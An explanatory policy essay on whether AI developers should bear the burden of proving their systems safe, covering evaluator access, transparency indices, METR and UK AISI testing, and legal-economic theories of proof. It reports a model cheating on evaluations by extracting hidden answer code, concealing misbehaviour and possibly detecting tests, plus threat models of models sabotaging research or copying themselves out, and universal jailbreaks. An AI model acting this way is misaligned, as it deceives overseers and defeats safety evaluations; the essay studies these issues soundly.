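# Developers' information advantage and the duty to produce evidence of AI safety

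## Who holds the evidence about an AI system's safety

The developer of an AI system is the organisation that trains it and controls it afterwards, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The developer holds most of the evidence about whether the system is safe: the system itself, the data used to train it, the tests that staff ran on it, and the record of how customers use it. Regulators, courts, independent testing groups and ordinary users normally see only the finished product and whatever documents the developer chooses to publish.

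Lawyers and economists have long argued that the party best placed to supply evidence should have to supply it. Since about 2023, writers on AI policy have applied this idea to AI developers, arguing that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, rather than outsiders having to show that the systems are dangerous. "Have to show" can mean two different duties, and the argument rests on factual claims that may not all hold.

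### What a developer has that outsiders lack

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model as often as they like, examine its internal computations as it runs, and train it further to remove its safeguards and see how it behaves without them. For many leading systems, outsiders can use only a chat window or a paid programming interface. Some developers publish their models' weights, and these models are called "open-weight".

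Even after publishing a model's weights, a developer has information that outsiders don't, including what data it trained on, how it filtered that data, and which design choices it tried and dropped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies usually say little about their training data. They have some legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but saying little can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Researchers have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from picking up knowledge about biological threats, but an outsider who cannot see the data has no good way to check whether a developer did that filtering.

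A developer also holds models that the public cannot access. It saves copies at stages of training and keeps some finished systems for its own staff. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer to the public. Old versions can matter as much as new ones, because a developer may update or withdraw a model after it causes harm, and then nobody outside can examine the version responsible.

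An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can guide a beginner through a cyberattack. The developer knows how every evaluation came out, including those the model failed and those staff abandoned or reran with different settings. Outsiders see a selection of these results in the system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards (some companies call it a model card). Occasionally a developer also writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In both documents, outsiders can read the developer's account of the evidence but cannot inspect the evidence itself.

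After release, the developer collects usage logs and reports of problems. The New York Times, which sued Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023 over the use of its articles, sought logs of what OpenAI's models had written for users, since these might show the models reproducing its text. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, report that by June 2025 the court had ordered OpenAI to keep its output logs, including chats that users had deleted, and that OpenAI appealed on grounds of user privacy. Without the order, evidence of whether the models had reproduced the newspaper's text could have been lost.

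Developers know much more about their systems than they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found an average of about 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from changes in method, since the team rewrote the indicators and added companies between the two editions. What companies left out is probably more informative than the average. They disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. Most published evaluations, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, and such overlap inflates a model's scores. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30, so releasing weights did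 not guarantee openness elsewhere.

Cen and colleagues add three often overlooked items to the list of what developers have: expertise, computing power and the software tools for studying large models. Outsiders need these to turn raw material into evidence. They also cannot easily build a comparable model to study instead, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

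### Burdens and standards of proof

The legal phrase "burden of proof" covers two separate duties, which an ordinary lawsuit can illustrate. Suppose a woman has stomach pains and an X-ray shows a surgical clamp inside her. She has had two operations, at two hospitals, and she sues the second. The dispute is over which operation left the clamp behind, and she was unconscious for both. The second hospital has the nurses' counts of the instruments before and after surgery, the inventory of every tray, and the names of everyone who was in the room.

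The burden of production is the duty to present evidence on an issue or lose on it. If the judge places this burden on the hospital, the hospital must present evidence of where the clamp came from or lose on that question. Presenting the count sheets meets the burden, even if they don't persuade the judge.

The burden of persuasion determines who loses when the judge has heard all the evidence and still cannot decide. Suppose the sheets show twenty clamps before the operation and twenty after, but a nurse testifies that she rushed the second count, and the first hospital has lost its records. The judge cannot tell which operation is the more likely source. On that evidence, the patient loses if she bears the burden of persuasion and wins if the hospital bears it. LSD.law's *Simple English definitions for legal terms* also calls this burden the "risk of non-persuasion".

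The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before accepting a claim. In most civil cases "more likely than not" is enough. Some issues require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which EBSCO's *Burden of proof* puts at roughly 90 to 95 per cent certainty. A patient who has the burden of proof and makes the judge 70 per cent sure of the claim wins under the ordinary civil standard but would fall well short of the criminal one.

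A legal system can set these three things separately. It could make the hospital hand over its records, leave the patient to persuade the judge, and keep the ordinary civil standard of proof. People mix up the three in everyday speech, and lawyers sometimes do too. FindLaw's *Burden of proof* uses the phrase for both production and persuasion, and notes that people sometimes use it for the standard as well.

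With AI, the judge's role might fall to a regulator deciding whether a company may release a model, or to a court hearing a claim for damages. The developer's position is similar to the hospital's. Unlike the hospital's count sheets, though, much of the evidence about an AI system exists only if somebody decides to run the test.

### The argument for putting the duty on developers

Akash Wasil's forum post *Reframing the burden of proof* (April 2023) is an early statement of this argument as applied to AI. Some people who worked on evaluations at the time treated a model as safe by default if independent testers found nothing wrong with it. Wasil wanted to reverse that default, and one of his three reasons concerned information. He expected many of the best tests to come from teams inside the AI companies, and he expected independent groups to have fewer resources, less technical expertise,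 less familiarity with language models and less access to the newest ones.

This forecast came without figures and mixes two kinds of advantage. An access asymmetry means one party can see or use evidence that the other cannot, while a knowledge asymmetry means one party can interpret the evidence better, even if both can see it. A court order to hand over files can narrow the access gap without narrowing the knowledge gap. Wasil's remaining reasons, the scale of the possible harm and the chance that tests will miss a danger, would apply even if developers had no information advantage.

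A year later Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, turned the idea into a proposal for regulation. A regulator would set an acceptable level for each type of risk, and a developer would have to show that its activities keep the risk below that level before going ahead. "A mere absence of clear evidence of danger" would not be enough. They justify the proposal mainly by comparison with other high-risk industries, such as nuclear power, and do not argue from the cost of evidence or access to it. But most of the evidence they want can come only from a developer. They divide the technical evidence into evidence about a model's outputs, its internal workings and its training process. An outsider with a chat window can gather some evidence about outputs, but studying the internals requires the weights, and studying the training process requires the developer's records. Operational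 evidence, such as how well a company protects its weights from theft and how it would respond to an emergency, also has to come from the developer.

Later work makes the appeal to companies' information advantage explicit. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) reviews several proposals for moving the burden onto AI companies, including safety cases and markets in which companies must buy compliance services. According to the paper, these proposals all share the reasoning that companies know more about their models than regulators do and so should "bear the risk" of demonstrating compliance.

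Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. The developer has exclusive access, or far better access than anyone else, to the evidence that bears on whether its system is safe.
2. The developer can therefore produce that evidence more cheaply than anyone else.
3. Whoever decides about the system needs that evidence.
4. A duty on the developer will bring reliable evidence out.
5. So the developer should bear the burden.

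Premise 1 is well supported for weights, training records and internal tests. It is weaker for what happens after release, because the hospitals, schools and firms that use the system hold much of the evidence of harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that use across many sectors makes it hard even for developers to follow everything their models do. Developers also cannot always predict what a new model will do, so they may have the best access to evidence and still know fairly little about its safety.

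Premise 2 infers from a developer's better access to evidence that it can produce that evidence at lower cost. This inference is strongest for evidence that already exists, since a developer can copy a folder of test results in an afternoon. By contrast, in the New York Times case, OpenAI gave the newspapers suing it two virtual machines on which to search its training data themselves. The Times said its side had spent over 150 hours searching when the programs and results stored on one of the machines were lost. Each side blamed the other, and the Times argued that OpenAI was best positioned to identify the articles in its own data. The inference is weaker for evidence that nobody has created yet. If a test needs virologists and a secure laboratory, a government institute might run it for less than a software company could, as long as the company gives the institute access to the model.

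A dispute over DNA software suggests that decision-makers often cannot rely on published descriptions alone, which bears on premise 3. Courts used a program called FST to weigh DNA evidence against defendants. As Cen and colleagues recount, a judge ordered disclosure of its source code, and an audit then found that the program left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA record. The published method did not reveal this choice, which overstated the likelihood of guilt. AI systems are probably at least as hard to judge from a description, since two models produced by nearly identical procedures can behave differently. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a related argument that the current shortage of evidence about AI risk is a reason to adopt rules that generate evidence rather than wait.

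This evidence is needed, but it may not settle whether a system is safe. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that a system will avoid a given harmful behaviour.

Premise 4 is a prediction about how companies will behave, and it seems the least secure of the four. A developer under a duty to report might skip tests that could turn out badly, withhold bad results, or design tests so that the model passes. Premise 4 is also in tension with premise 1. The more exclusive the developer's access, the stronger the case for making it produce the evidence, but the harder it is for others to check that evidence.

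Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is ambiguous, because "the burden" could mean the burden of production or the burden of persuasion. Both readings appear in the early texts. The full title of Wasil's post calls on companies to "prove that models are safe", which sounds like persuasion, but the body asks them to provide evidence proactively, which is closer to production. A requirement to show that risk is below a set level, as in *Affirmative safety*, leans towards persuasion, because a developer with inconclusive evidence would not meet it.

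Suppose a developer runs forty tests on whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon and gives the regulator every result, but the regulator's experts still disagree about whether the model is safe. If the developer has only the burden of production, it has done what the law asked, and some other rule must decide whether it can release the model. If it has the burden of persuasion, it loses and cannot release the model. All four premises concern how to get evidence, so they don't directly justify ruling against a developer that has handed over everything it has. Justifying that would take a further argument, perhaps from the scale of the possible harm.

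## Access to the evidence and the ability to interpret it

Premise 1, that the developer has exclusive or far better access to the evidence, treats three advantages as one, and the patient with the surgical clamp lacks all three. She lacks access because she cannot see the hospital's count sheets. She can get a copy of her X-ray, but she lacks the knowledge to read it as a radiologist would. She also lacks the means to create new evidence. A laboratory could perhaps match the clamp's steel to one hospital's supplier, but nobody has run that test and she has no laboratory.

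Different remedies close these gaps. If the patient lacks access, the hospital can disclose its records, or a judge can let her expert inspect them. If she lacks knowledge, she can hire a radiologist, or a court can pay for one. If she lacks the means to run a missing test, the law can fund her laboratory or order the hospital to run the test in its own.

Access, expertise and a duty to test do not substitute for one another. To learn from a model's weights, a regulator needs both access to them and staff who can run them. A duty to test does not reduce the developer's information advantage, but it requires the developer to use that advantage to produce evidence about the model's safety.

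Testing can be expensive enough that money matters even to well-connected outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate how dangerous a model is in cyberattacks. It said the most informative evaluations "may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, accepts no payment for its evaluations. But it acknowledges in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units of text companies use to measure use of their models. Part of METR's capacity to test therefore comes from the companies whose models it tests.

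### What companies tell the public

The public has the least access. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose latest edition dates from December 2025, is the most systematic measure of what companies tell the public. Of the 100 indicators that Wan and colleagues scored, 34 concern what went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and safeguards, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company responds to problems. The team approached 23 companies and scored 13. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that reported on themselves. The team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

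The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but this rise is as hard to interpret as the later fall because the team began asking companies to submit reports in 2024. Companies used these reports to publish previously private information on an average of nearly 17 indicators each. Some of the later fall, though, reflects a real drop in disclosure that the rewritten indicators cannot explain. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

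The spread of scores is more informative. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that these two companies share nothing about their training data, their models' risks or the steps they take to reduce them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. IBM's score suggests that a company can publish most of this information if it wants to, so developers' exclusive access to it is largely their own choice. But secrecy may be worth less to IBM than to companies competing to build the most capable model, whose evidence matters most.

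The Index covers only what companies make public. An evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement may see much more, depending on the kind of access.

### What each kind of access allows an outsider to learn

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. If she has only the public product and the model refuses her questions, she cannot tell whether it could have answered them. The company may also limit how many questions she can send, which can leave her with too few answers for reliable statistics.

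Black-box access lets her send inputs before release and read the outputs, without seeing inside the model. A developer can make this far more informative than the public product. It can supply a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, and show her the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. This lets her see whether the instructions for growing the virus are any good. But she cannot try every way of asking, so a poor answer may mean only that she asked badly. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour.

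Grey-box access exposes some of the model's internals to the evaluator. She might see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model considered each possible next piece of text, and use them to estimate its performance without sampling thousands of answers. She might also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples she chooses. If a little training on laboratory protocols turns a useless answer into a competent one, the ability was probably already there and easy to bring out, and a determined user might manage it too. Fine-tuning therefore gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

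With white-box access, an evaluator can read and change a model's activations (its internal numbers as it processes a question), use its gradients (which show how to adjust its weights during training), and train it toward an objective she chooses. She can look for internal patterns that accompany dishonest answers, or change the model's internal state directly and observe the effect on its output. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that tests of inputs and outputs had missed.

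Labels for types of access, such as "white-box", do not have fixed meanings. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses "white-box" to include the training data and development documents as well as the weights. An evaluator with white-box access in the narrower sense, which leaves out those data and documents, could still know nothing about how the company made the model.

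Such information can change how a test result should be interpreted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of it in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but raised the concern that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues argue that full transcripts of the developer's own tests could help evaluators distinguish genuine good behaviour from good behaviour prompted by the test. Disclosing this material gives evaluators more evidence and also some of the knowledge needed to interpret it, because part of what the developer's staff know comes from what they saw earlier.

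Evaluators also need enough time. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Longer evaluations cause delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the evaluators may end up testing a different version from the one the developer releases.

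Besides avoiding embarrassment, developers have security reasons to limit access. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and criminals could obtain successful attacks that an evaluator stores carelessly. Hurel and colleagues, who wrote with Google's support after workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists, found that security worries lead companies to restrict access and leave evaluators without the information they need. Charnock and colleagues are more optimistic. They think evaluators could do most of their work on the developer's premises or through interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, but concede that some helpful privacy-preserving tools are still too slow or awkward for wide use.

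### The terms evaluators have worked under

The time evaluators get with a model varies widely. METR received OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The fullest recent account of access terms concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI announced in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR (2026) API access to the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought. It also supplied a setup guide and answered METR's questions about risk. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, this is black-box access with extra information. METR is among the best-connected evaluators, but its report mentions no access to the model's internals or ability to fine-tune it.

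METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that it completes half the time. The model cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours, well outside the range its tasks can measure, when it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of its figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

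An earlier METR report is more explicit about this dependence. In evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR listed the assurances it had relied on from OpenAI, including that training had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that the company knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and assumed they were true.

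Confidentiality limits what evaluators can tell others. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its GPT-5.6 Sol report before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could lawfully have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight".

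UK AISI has more staff and the backing of a government. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the institute's evaluation team as one of the largest in the world, and Hurel and colleagues count 30 models it assessed between 2023 and 2025. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

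That access depends on the company's consent. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* summarises Financial Times reporting that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to AISI first, though similar American organisations received it. It was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic has not confirmed its reasons. The American government had briefly barred foreign users from two earlier Anthropic models in June, so access may depend on the government's permission as well as the developer's. At about the same time as the Mythos 5.1 launch, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

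Outsiders also know little about what the evaluators have seen. In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked whether AISI had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no running commentary on the models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By July he had told Parliament that AISI received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). Britain had not made such testing compulsory.

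### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights removes the developer's most distinctive advantage, because anyone with suitable hardware can then do most of what white-box access allows, without permission or a confidentiality agreement. For example, METR evaluated DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in early 2025 without the company's involvement.

Developers usually keep their training data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required for AI by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Companies can release more if they choose. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data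 and training code.

How much the missing data matters depends on what the outsider wants to find out. An outsider can test whether a model will help with a cyberattack by running it. To check whether the developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, she would have to look for clues, perhaps by fine-tuning the model on a little biology and measuring how fast the ability appears. Developers also still have more computing power. An outsider may be able to run an open model on modest hardware, but properly testing a filter's effect would mean retraining the model from scratch on different data, which can cost as much as building the original did.

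Timing also limits the benefit of open weights. Outsiders usually get them on the day of release, too late to influence the decision to release them. For a safety decision made before release, an open-weight developer has nearly the same access advantage as a closed one.

### Models that their own makers do not understand

A developer can have access to every file and still be unable to explain its model's behavior. Hiring experts would not help, because they can't explain it either.

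OpenAI's assurances to METR illustrate the problem. In several of them, OpenAI states that it knows of no evidence, or sees no particular reason, that would undermine METR's conclusions. These statements are reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI looked for such evidence, including signs that the model was hiding its abilities, and METR had no independent way to find out how hard it had looked.

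Better test results can even increase the uncertainty. By monitoring its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had caught the model concealing misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less often, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. In METR's view, determining whether a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour better requires deep access to the developer's internal systems and is impossible in an ordinary test before release.

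When nobody can yet interpret the evidence, a developer's better access to it supports a duty to share the raw evidence more strongly than a duty to explain it. A hundred outside researchers with the transcripts may work out something the company's own team did not.

### Threats that governments understand better

Governments know more than developers about some dangers. To judge whether a model's advice about a nerve agent is dangerous, an evaluator has to know which steps usually defeat people who try to make one. The best information on this may be in classified files on past weapons programmes. Similarly, intelligence agencies may know which software flaws hostile states are already exploiting. A company's chemist can see that the nerve agent advice is accurate without knowing that it supplies the detail most attempts lack. Disclosure by the developer does not solve this problem, and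 officials may have no lawful way to tell the company what they know.

The obvious remedy is to let cleared government staff test the model, or to give some of the company's staff security clearances, so that the same people have access to both the model and the relevant knowledge. Some contact of this kind already happens. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) states that the company showed the American government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch, and began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The card does not say what the officials knew or feared.

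Many governments lack the technical understanding to oversee AI, as The Star notes, and most have no body like AISI. Officials who understand a weapon but cannot run the model need the developer's help to test the model, just as the developer needs their knowledge of the weapon.

### Models that never leave the company

Outsiders can ask for evidence only if they suspect it exists, and they may not suspect it when a company keeps a model for its own staff. Such a model can do harm before any customer uses it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, describes three ways this could happen. A thief could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model itself could pursue aims its developers did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. Tests timed to a public release would come too late to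 prevent any of these.

The usual remedies for unequal access work only if someone knows what to ask for. A court can order a company to produce a document, and an inspector can demand to see a machine, but neither can name a model that the company has never mentioned. Outsiders have to guess what a company is using internally. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months. It started the projection before the model's release, in case OpenAI had already been using something similar internally.

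METR proposed that companies test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, publish policies on how they will disclose such abilities, and protect whistleblowers better. It acknowledged that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft. A company could avoid most of this trade-off between disclosure and security by telling a regulator in confidence that the model exists.

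### Faults that outsiders find

Critics often reply that premise 1 overstates the developer's advantage, because outsiders keep finding faults in models that the developer has already tested. Hurel and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the pace of the work and the pressure to sell can leave even a well-intentioned company with blind spots.

The strongest evidence that outsiders can bring useful tests of their own comes from AISI. Its testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined over two years, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's safety rules across many kinds of request. The time they needed rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, so the safeguards were improving but still failed. eWeek's *Anthropic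 Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI's findings led Anthropic to change its defences. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, which detected an unusually high rate of cheating, is another example.

These cases show that developers have no monopoly on knowledge. They are less informative about access, because the evaluators often worked with material the companies had given them. AISI's testers had early versions of Anthropic's safeguards and data from its classifiers, the filters that flag dangerous requests. Without these, the testers would probably have found less, or found it later.

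The published accounts also do not establish that the companies had missed these faults. Anthropic may have known in a general way that its defences were weak, and outsiders cannot count the faults that a company finds and repairs without disclosing them. OpenAI had itself caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving and told METR.

Outsiders can show that a model is dangerous more easily than they can show that it is safe. Someone with only chat access can prove that a safeguard fails by getting past it once. But to support the claim that a model cannot help make a weapon, an evaluator needs a wide range of tests, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and ideally the chance to fine-tune it. Only the developer can provide most of these.

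### Where the premise holds

Premise 1 is accurate for some kinds of evidence and wrong for others, as the table sets out.

| Evidence | Outsiders' access | Who can best interpret it | What would narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, training records and internal tests | Little for the public, some for evaluators on the developer's terms | Usually the developer, whose staff know how they made the model | Disclosure or inspection |
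| Inside of a closed model | None for the public, seldom much for evaluators | Nobody reliably, though outside researchers have useful methods | Fine-tuning and white-box access |
| Behaviour of a released model | Good, apart from versions without safeguards | Developers and outsiders both | More computing power for outsiders |
| Danger of advice about weapons or cyberattacks | Depends on access to a version that doesn't refuse | Often governments | Tests by people with security clearance |
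| Internal-only models | None unless the company reports them | The developer, for lack of anyone else | A duty to report that they exist |
| Tests that nobody has run | No one has the evidence yet | Depends on the subject | A duty to test, or funds for others to test |

Developers have exclusive access to the evidence in the first row and the row on internal-only models, at least until a company publishes it, leaks it or has to disclose it to a court. The developer of a closed model decides how much access others get to its weights, and has usually given evaluators less than is technically possible. The case for exclusive access is weak for the behaviour of a product that millions of people use, and developers may know less than others about classified threats.

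The developer's advantage therefore comes mostly from access, and to a lesser degree from resources. A company can hand over its files more easily than its staff's experience. This weakens any claim that the developer should also interpret those files.

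## Why the cheapest producer of evidence should supply it

Premise 2 is that the developer can produce evidence of safety more cheaply than anyone else. Even if that is true, it does not establish a duty to produce the evidence, because the law does not usually make people do a job just because they could do it at the lowest cost. The argument also needs reasons why courts and regulators should care about the cost of proof and why they should place that cost on the party for whom it is lowest.

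In an essay on evidence in *The Works, Volume VI* (1843), the English philosopher and law reformer Jeremy Bentham proposed placing the burden of proof on the party "on whom it will sit lightest". He counted vexation and delay as part of the burden, along with expense. Proving a case takes time and money whoever does it, so a court that wants to waste less should give the job to the party that finds it easiest.

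Jody Kraus, a law professor, revived the idea in a 1994 article on disputes over the sale of goods. Stein (1996), in *Allocating the Burden of Proof in Sales Litigation*, sets out Kraus's argument in order to attack it. Suppose a builder receives a load of steel and complains that it falls below the agreed grade. Under the American commercial code, the seller must prove that the steel met the grade if the builder rejected it, and the builder must prove that it did not if he accepted it. Kraus thought the burden should go to the cheapest producer of cost-effective evidence, roughly evidence that improves the decision by more than it costs to get. He considered identifying that party by who has the steel or by who could inspect it on delivery. Buyers mostly complain after taking the goods, so both methods usually identify the buyer, and Kraus would have given the buyer the burden from delivery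 onwards.

In Kraus's account, the burden passes to the buyer with the goods, which fits AI systems badly. A builder who has the steel can cut a piece off and test it. A hospital that pays to use an AI system through an interface doesn't hold the system itself, and most of the cheap evidence stays with the developer after the sale. The hospital does gain evidence about use, such as how often its doctors had to correct the system. Stein, following the legal scholar James Thayer, accepts cheap access to evidence as a reason for assigning the burden of production but not the burden of persuasion.

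### Avoiding harm and proving safety

Accident law has a similar, better-known rule. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay for an accident, meaning the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book in fifty years of writing on tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, describe its aim as keeping down the combined cost of accidents and precautions, of spreading the risk, and of running the legal system. Suppose trains damage a farmer's crops, and the railway could prevent this with a $1,000 guard while the farmer would need $10,000 of fencing. Making the railway pay for the damage gives it a reason to fit the guard.

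A precaution can prevent harm even if no court ever hears of it, but evidence about safety protects people only if somebody acts on it, for instance by refusing permission for a release. A test result is therefore far more useful to a regulator that can stop a launch than to one that can't.

The party that can avoid a harm most cheaply may not be the one that can most cheaply produce evidence about it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read scans. The cheapest way to avoid missing a tumour may be for a radiologist to look at every scan the system marks as clear, which would make the hospital the cheapest cost avoider. But the cheapest evidence of how often the system misses tumours is probably in the developer's test records. A lawmaker who confused the two roles might charge the developer for errors the hospital could easily have caught, or make the hospital prove things it cannot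 know.

Calabresi's approach also reduces the need for proof because he favoured strict liability, under which a party pays for the harm whether or not it was careful. Courts don't have to decide how careful it was, and a company that expects to pay for any harm has its own reason to test. This is little help to a regulator who must decide before any harm has happened, which is when proposals such as *Affirmative safety* require the evidence.

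Economists have since applied the same sort of accounting to proof. In *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* (1999), Richard Posner, then an American appeals judge, treats a trial as a search for evidence. Bentham's maxim covers only the cost of gathering evidence, but Posner adds the cost of presenting it and the cost of wrong decisions, which he estimates as the chance of a mistake times the amount at stake. If one case in ten goes wrong and the average stakes are $100,000, mistakes cost an average of $10,000 a case. More evidence costs more but prevents more mistakes, so the search should stop when the next piece of evidence would cost as much as the mistakes it would prevent.

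### When the challenger should have the burden

Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier turned the maxim into a precise rule. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, use "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production, and ask which way of assigning it makes the dispute cheapest to resolve. One party, the challenger, claims that something harmful happened, and the other, the defender, denies it. They make three assumptions:

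1. Both parties have access to a body of evidence that settles the question, to whatever standard of proof the court uses, and both know what it shows.
2. The evidence comes as a single block, so the court sees all of it or none of it.
3. Presenting the evidence costs little enough that either party will do it if it has to in order to win.

Suppose the patient with the surgical clamp and the second hospital both know what the hospital's count sheets show, and the burden is on her, so she loses if the court sees no evidence. The hospital never presents the sheets. If they clear it, it wins without paying to present them, and if they show that it left the clamp, presenting them would only hurt it. The patient knows this, so she presents the sheets when they support her. When they don't, she would lose anyway, so she doesn't pay to present them.

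If the hospital has the burden, the patient has no reason to present anything, and the hospital presents the sheets only when they clear it.

So only the party with the burden ever presents evidence, and only when the evidence is on its side. The right party also wins under either arrangement. If the hospital has the burden and produces nothing, the court can infer that the sheets were against it, since otherwise it would have shown them. The choice of burden therefore affects only the cost of proof. When the challenger has the burden, somebody pays for proof only in cases where the claim of harm is true, and when the defender has it, only in cases where the claim is false. The challenger should have the burden when

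P(harmful) × challenger's cost < P(not harmful) × defender's cost

and the defender should have it when the inequality runs the other way.

This is more demanding than Bentham's maxim because it weights each party's cost by how often that party would have to bear it. A defender who is nearly always in the right would have to prove it over and over.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator would need $20 million to show that an AI system is dangerous, because it must hire specialists and build its own tests, while the developer would need $2 million to show that the system is safe. If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, the expected cost of proof in millions of dollars is 20p with the burden on the regulator and 2(1 − p) with the burden on the developer. Placing the burden on the developer is therefore cheaper when p is above 2/22, or about 9 per cent.

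| Chance that the system is dangerous | Expected cost, burden on regulator | Expected cost, burden on developer | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.0m | $1.9m | Regulator |
| 9.1% | $1.8m | $1.8m | Equal |
| 20% | $4.0m | $1.6m | Developer |
| 50% | $10.0m | $1.0m | Developer |

The result at 5 per cent is surprising because the regulator has the burden even though its proof costs ten times as much. If five of a hundred systems are dangerous, a regulator with the burden proves five cases at $20 million each, for a total of $100 million. If developers have the burden instead, they prove safety ninety-five times at $2 million each, for $190 million.

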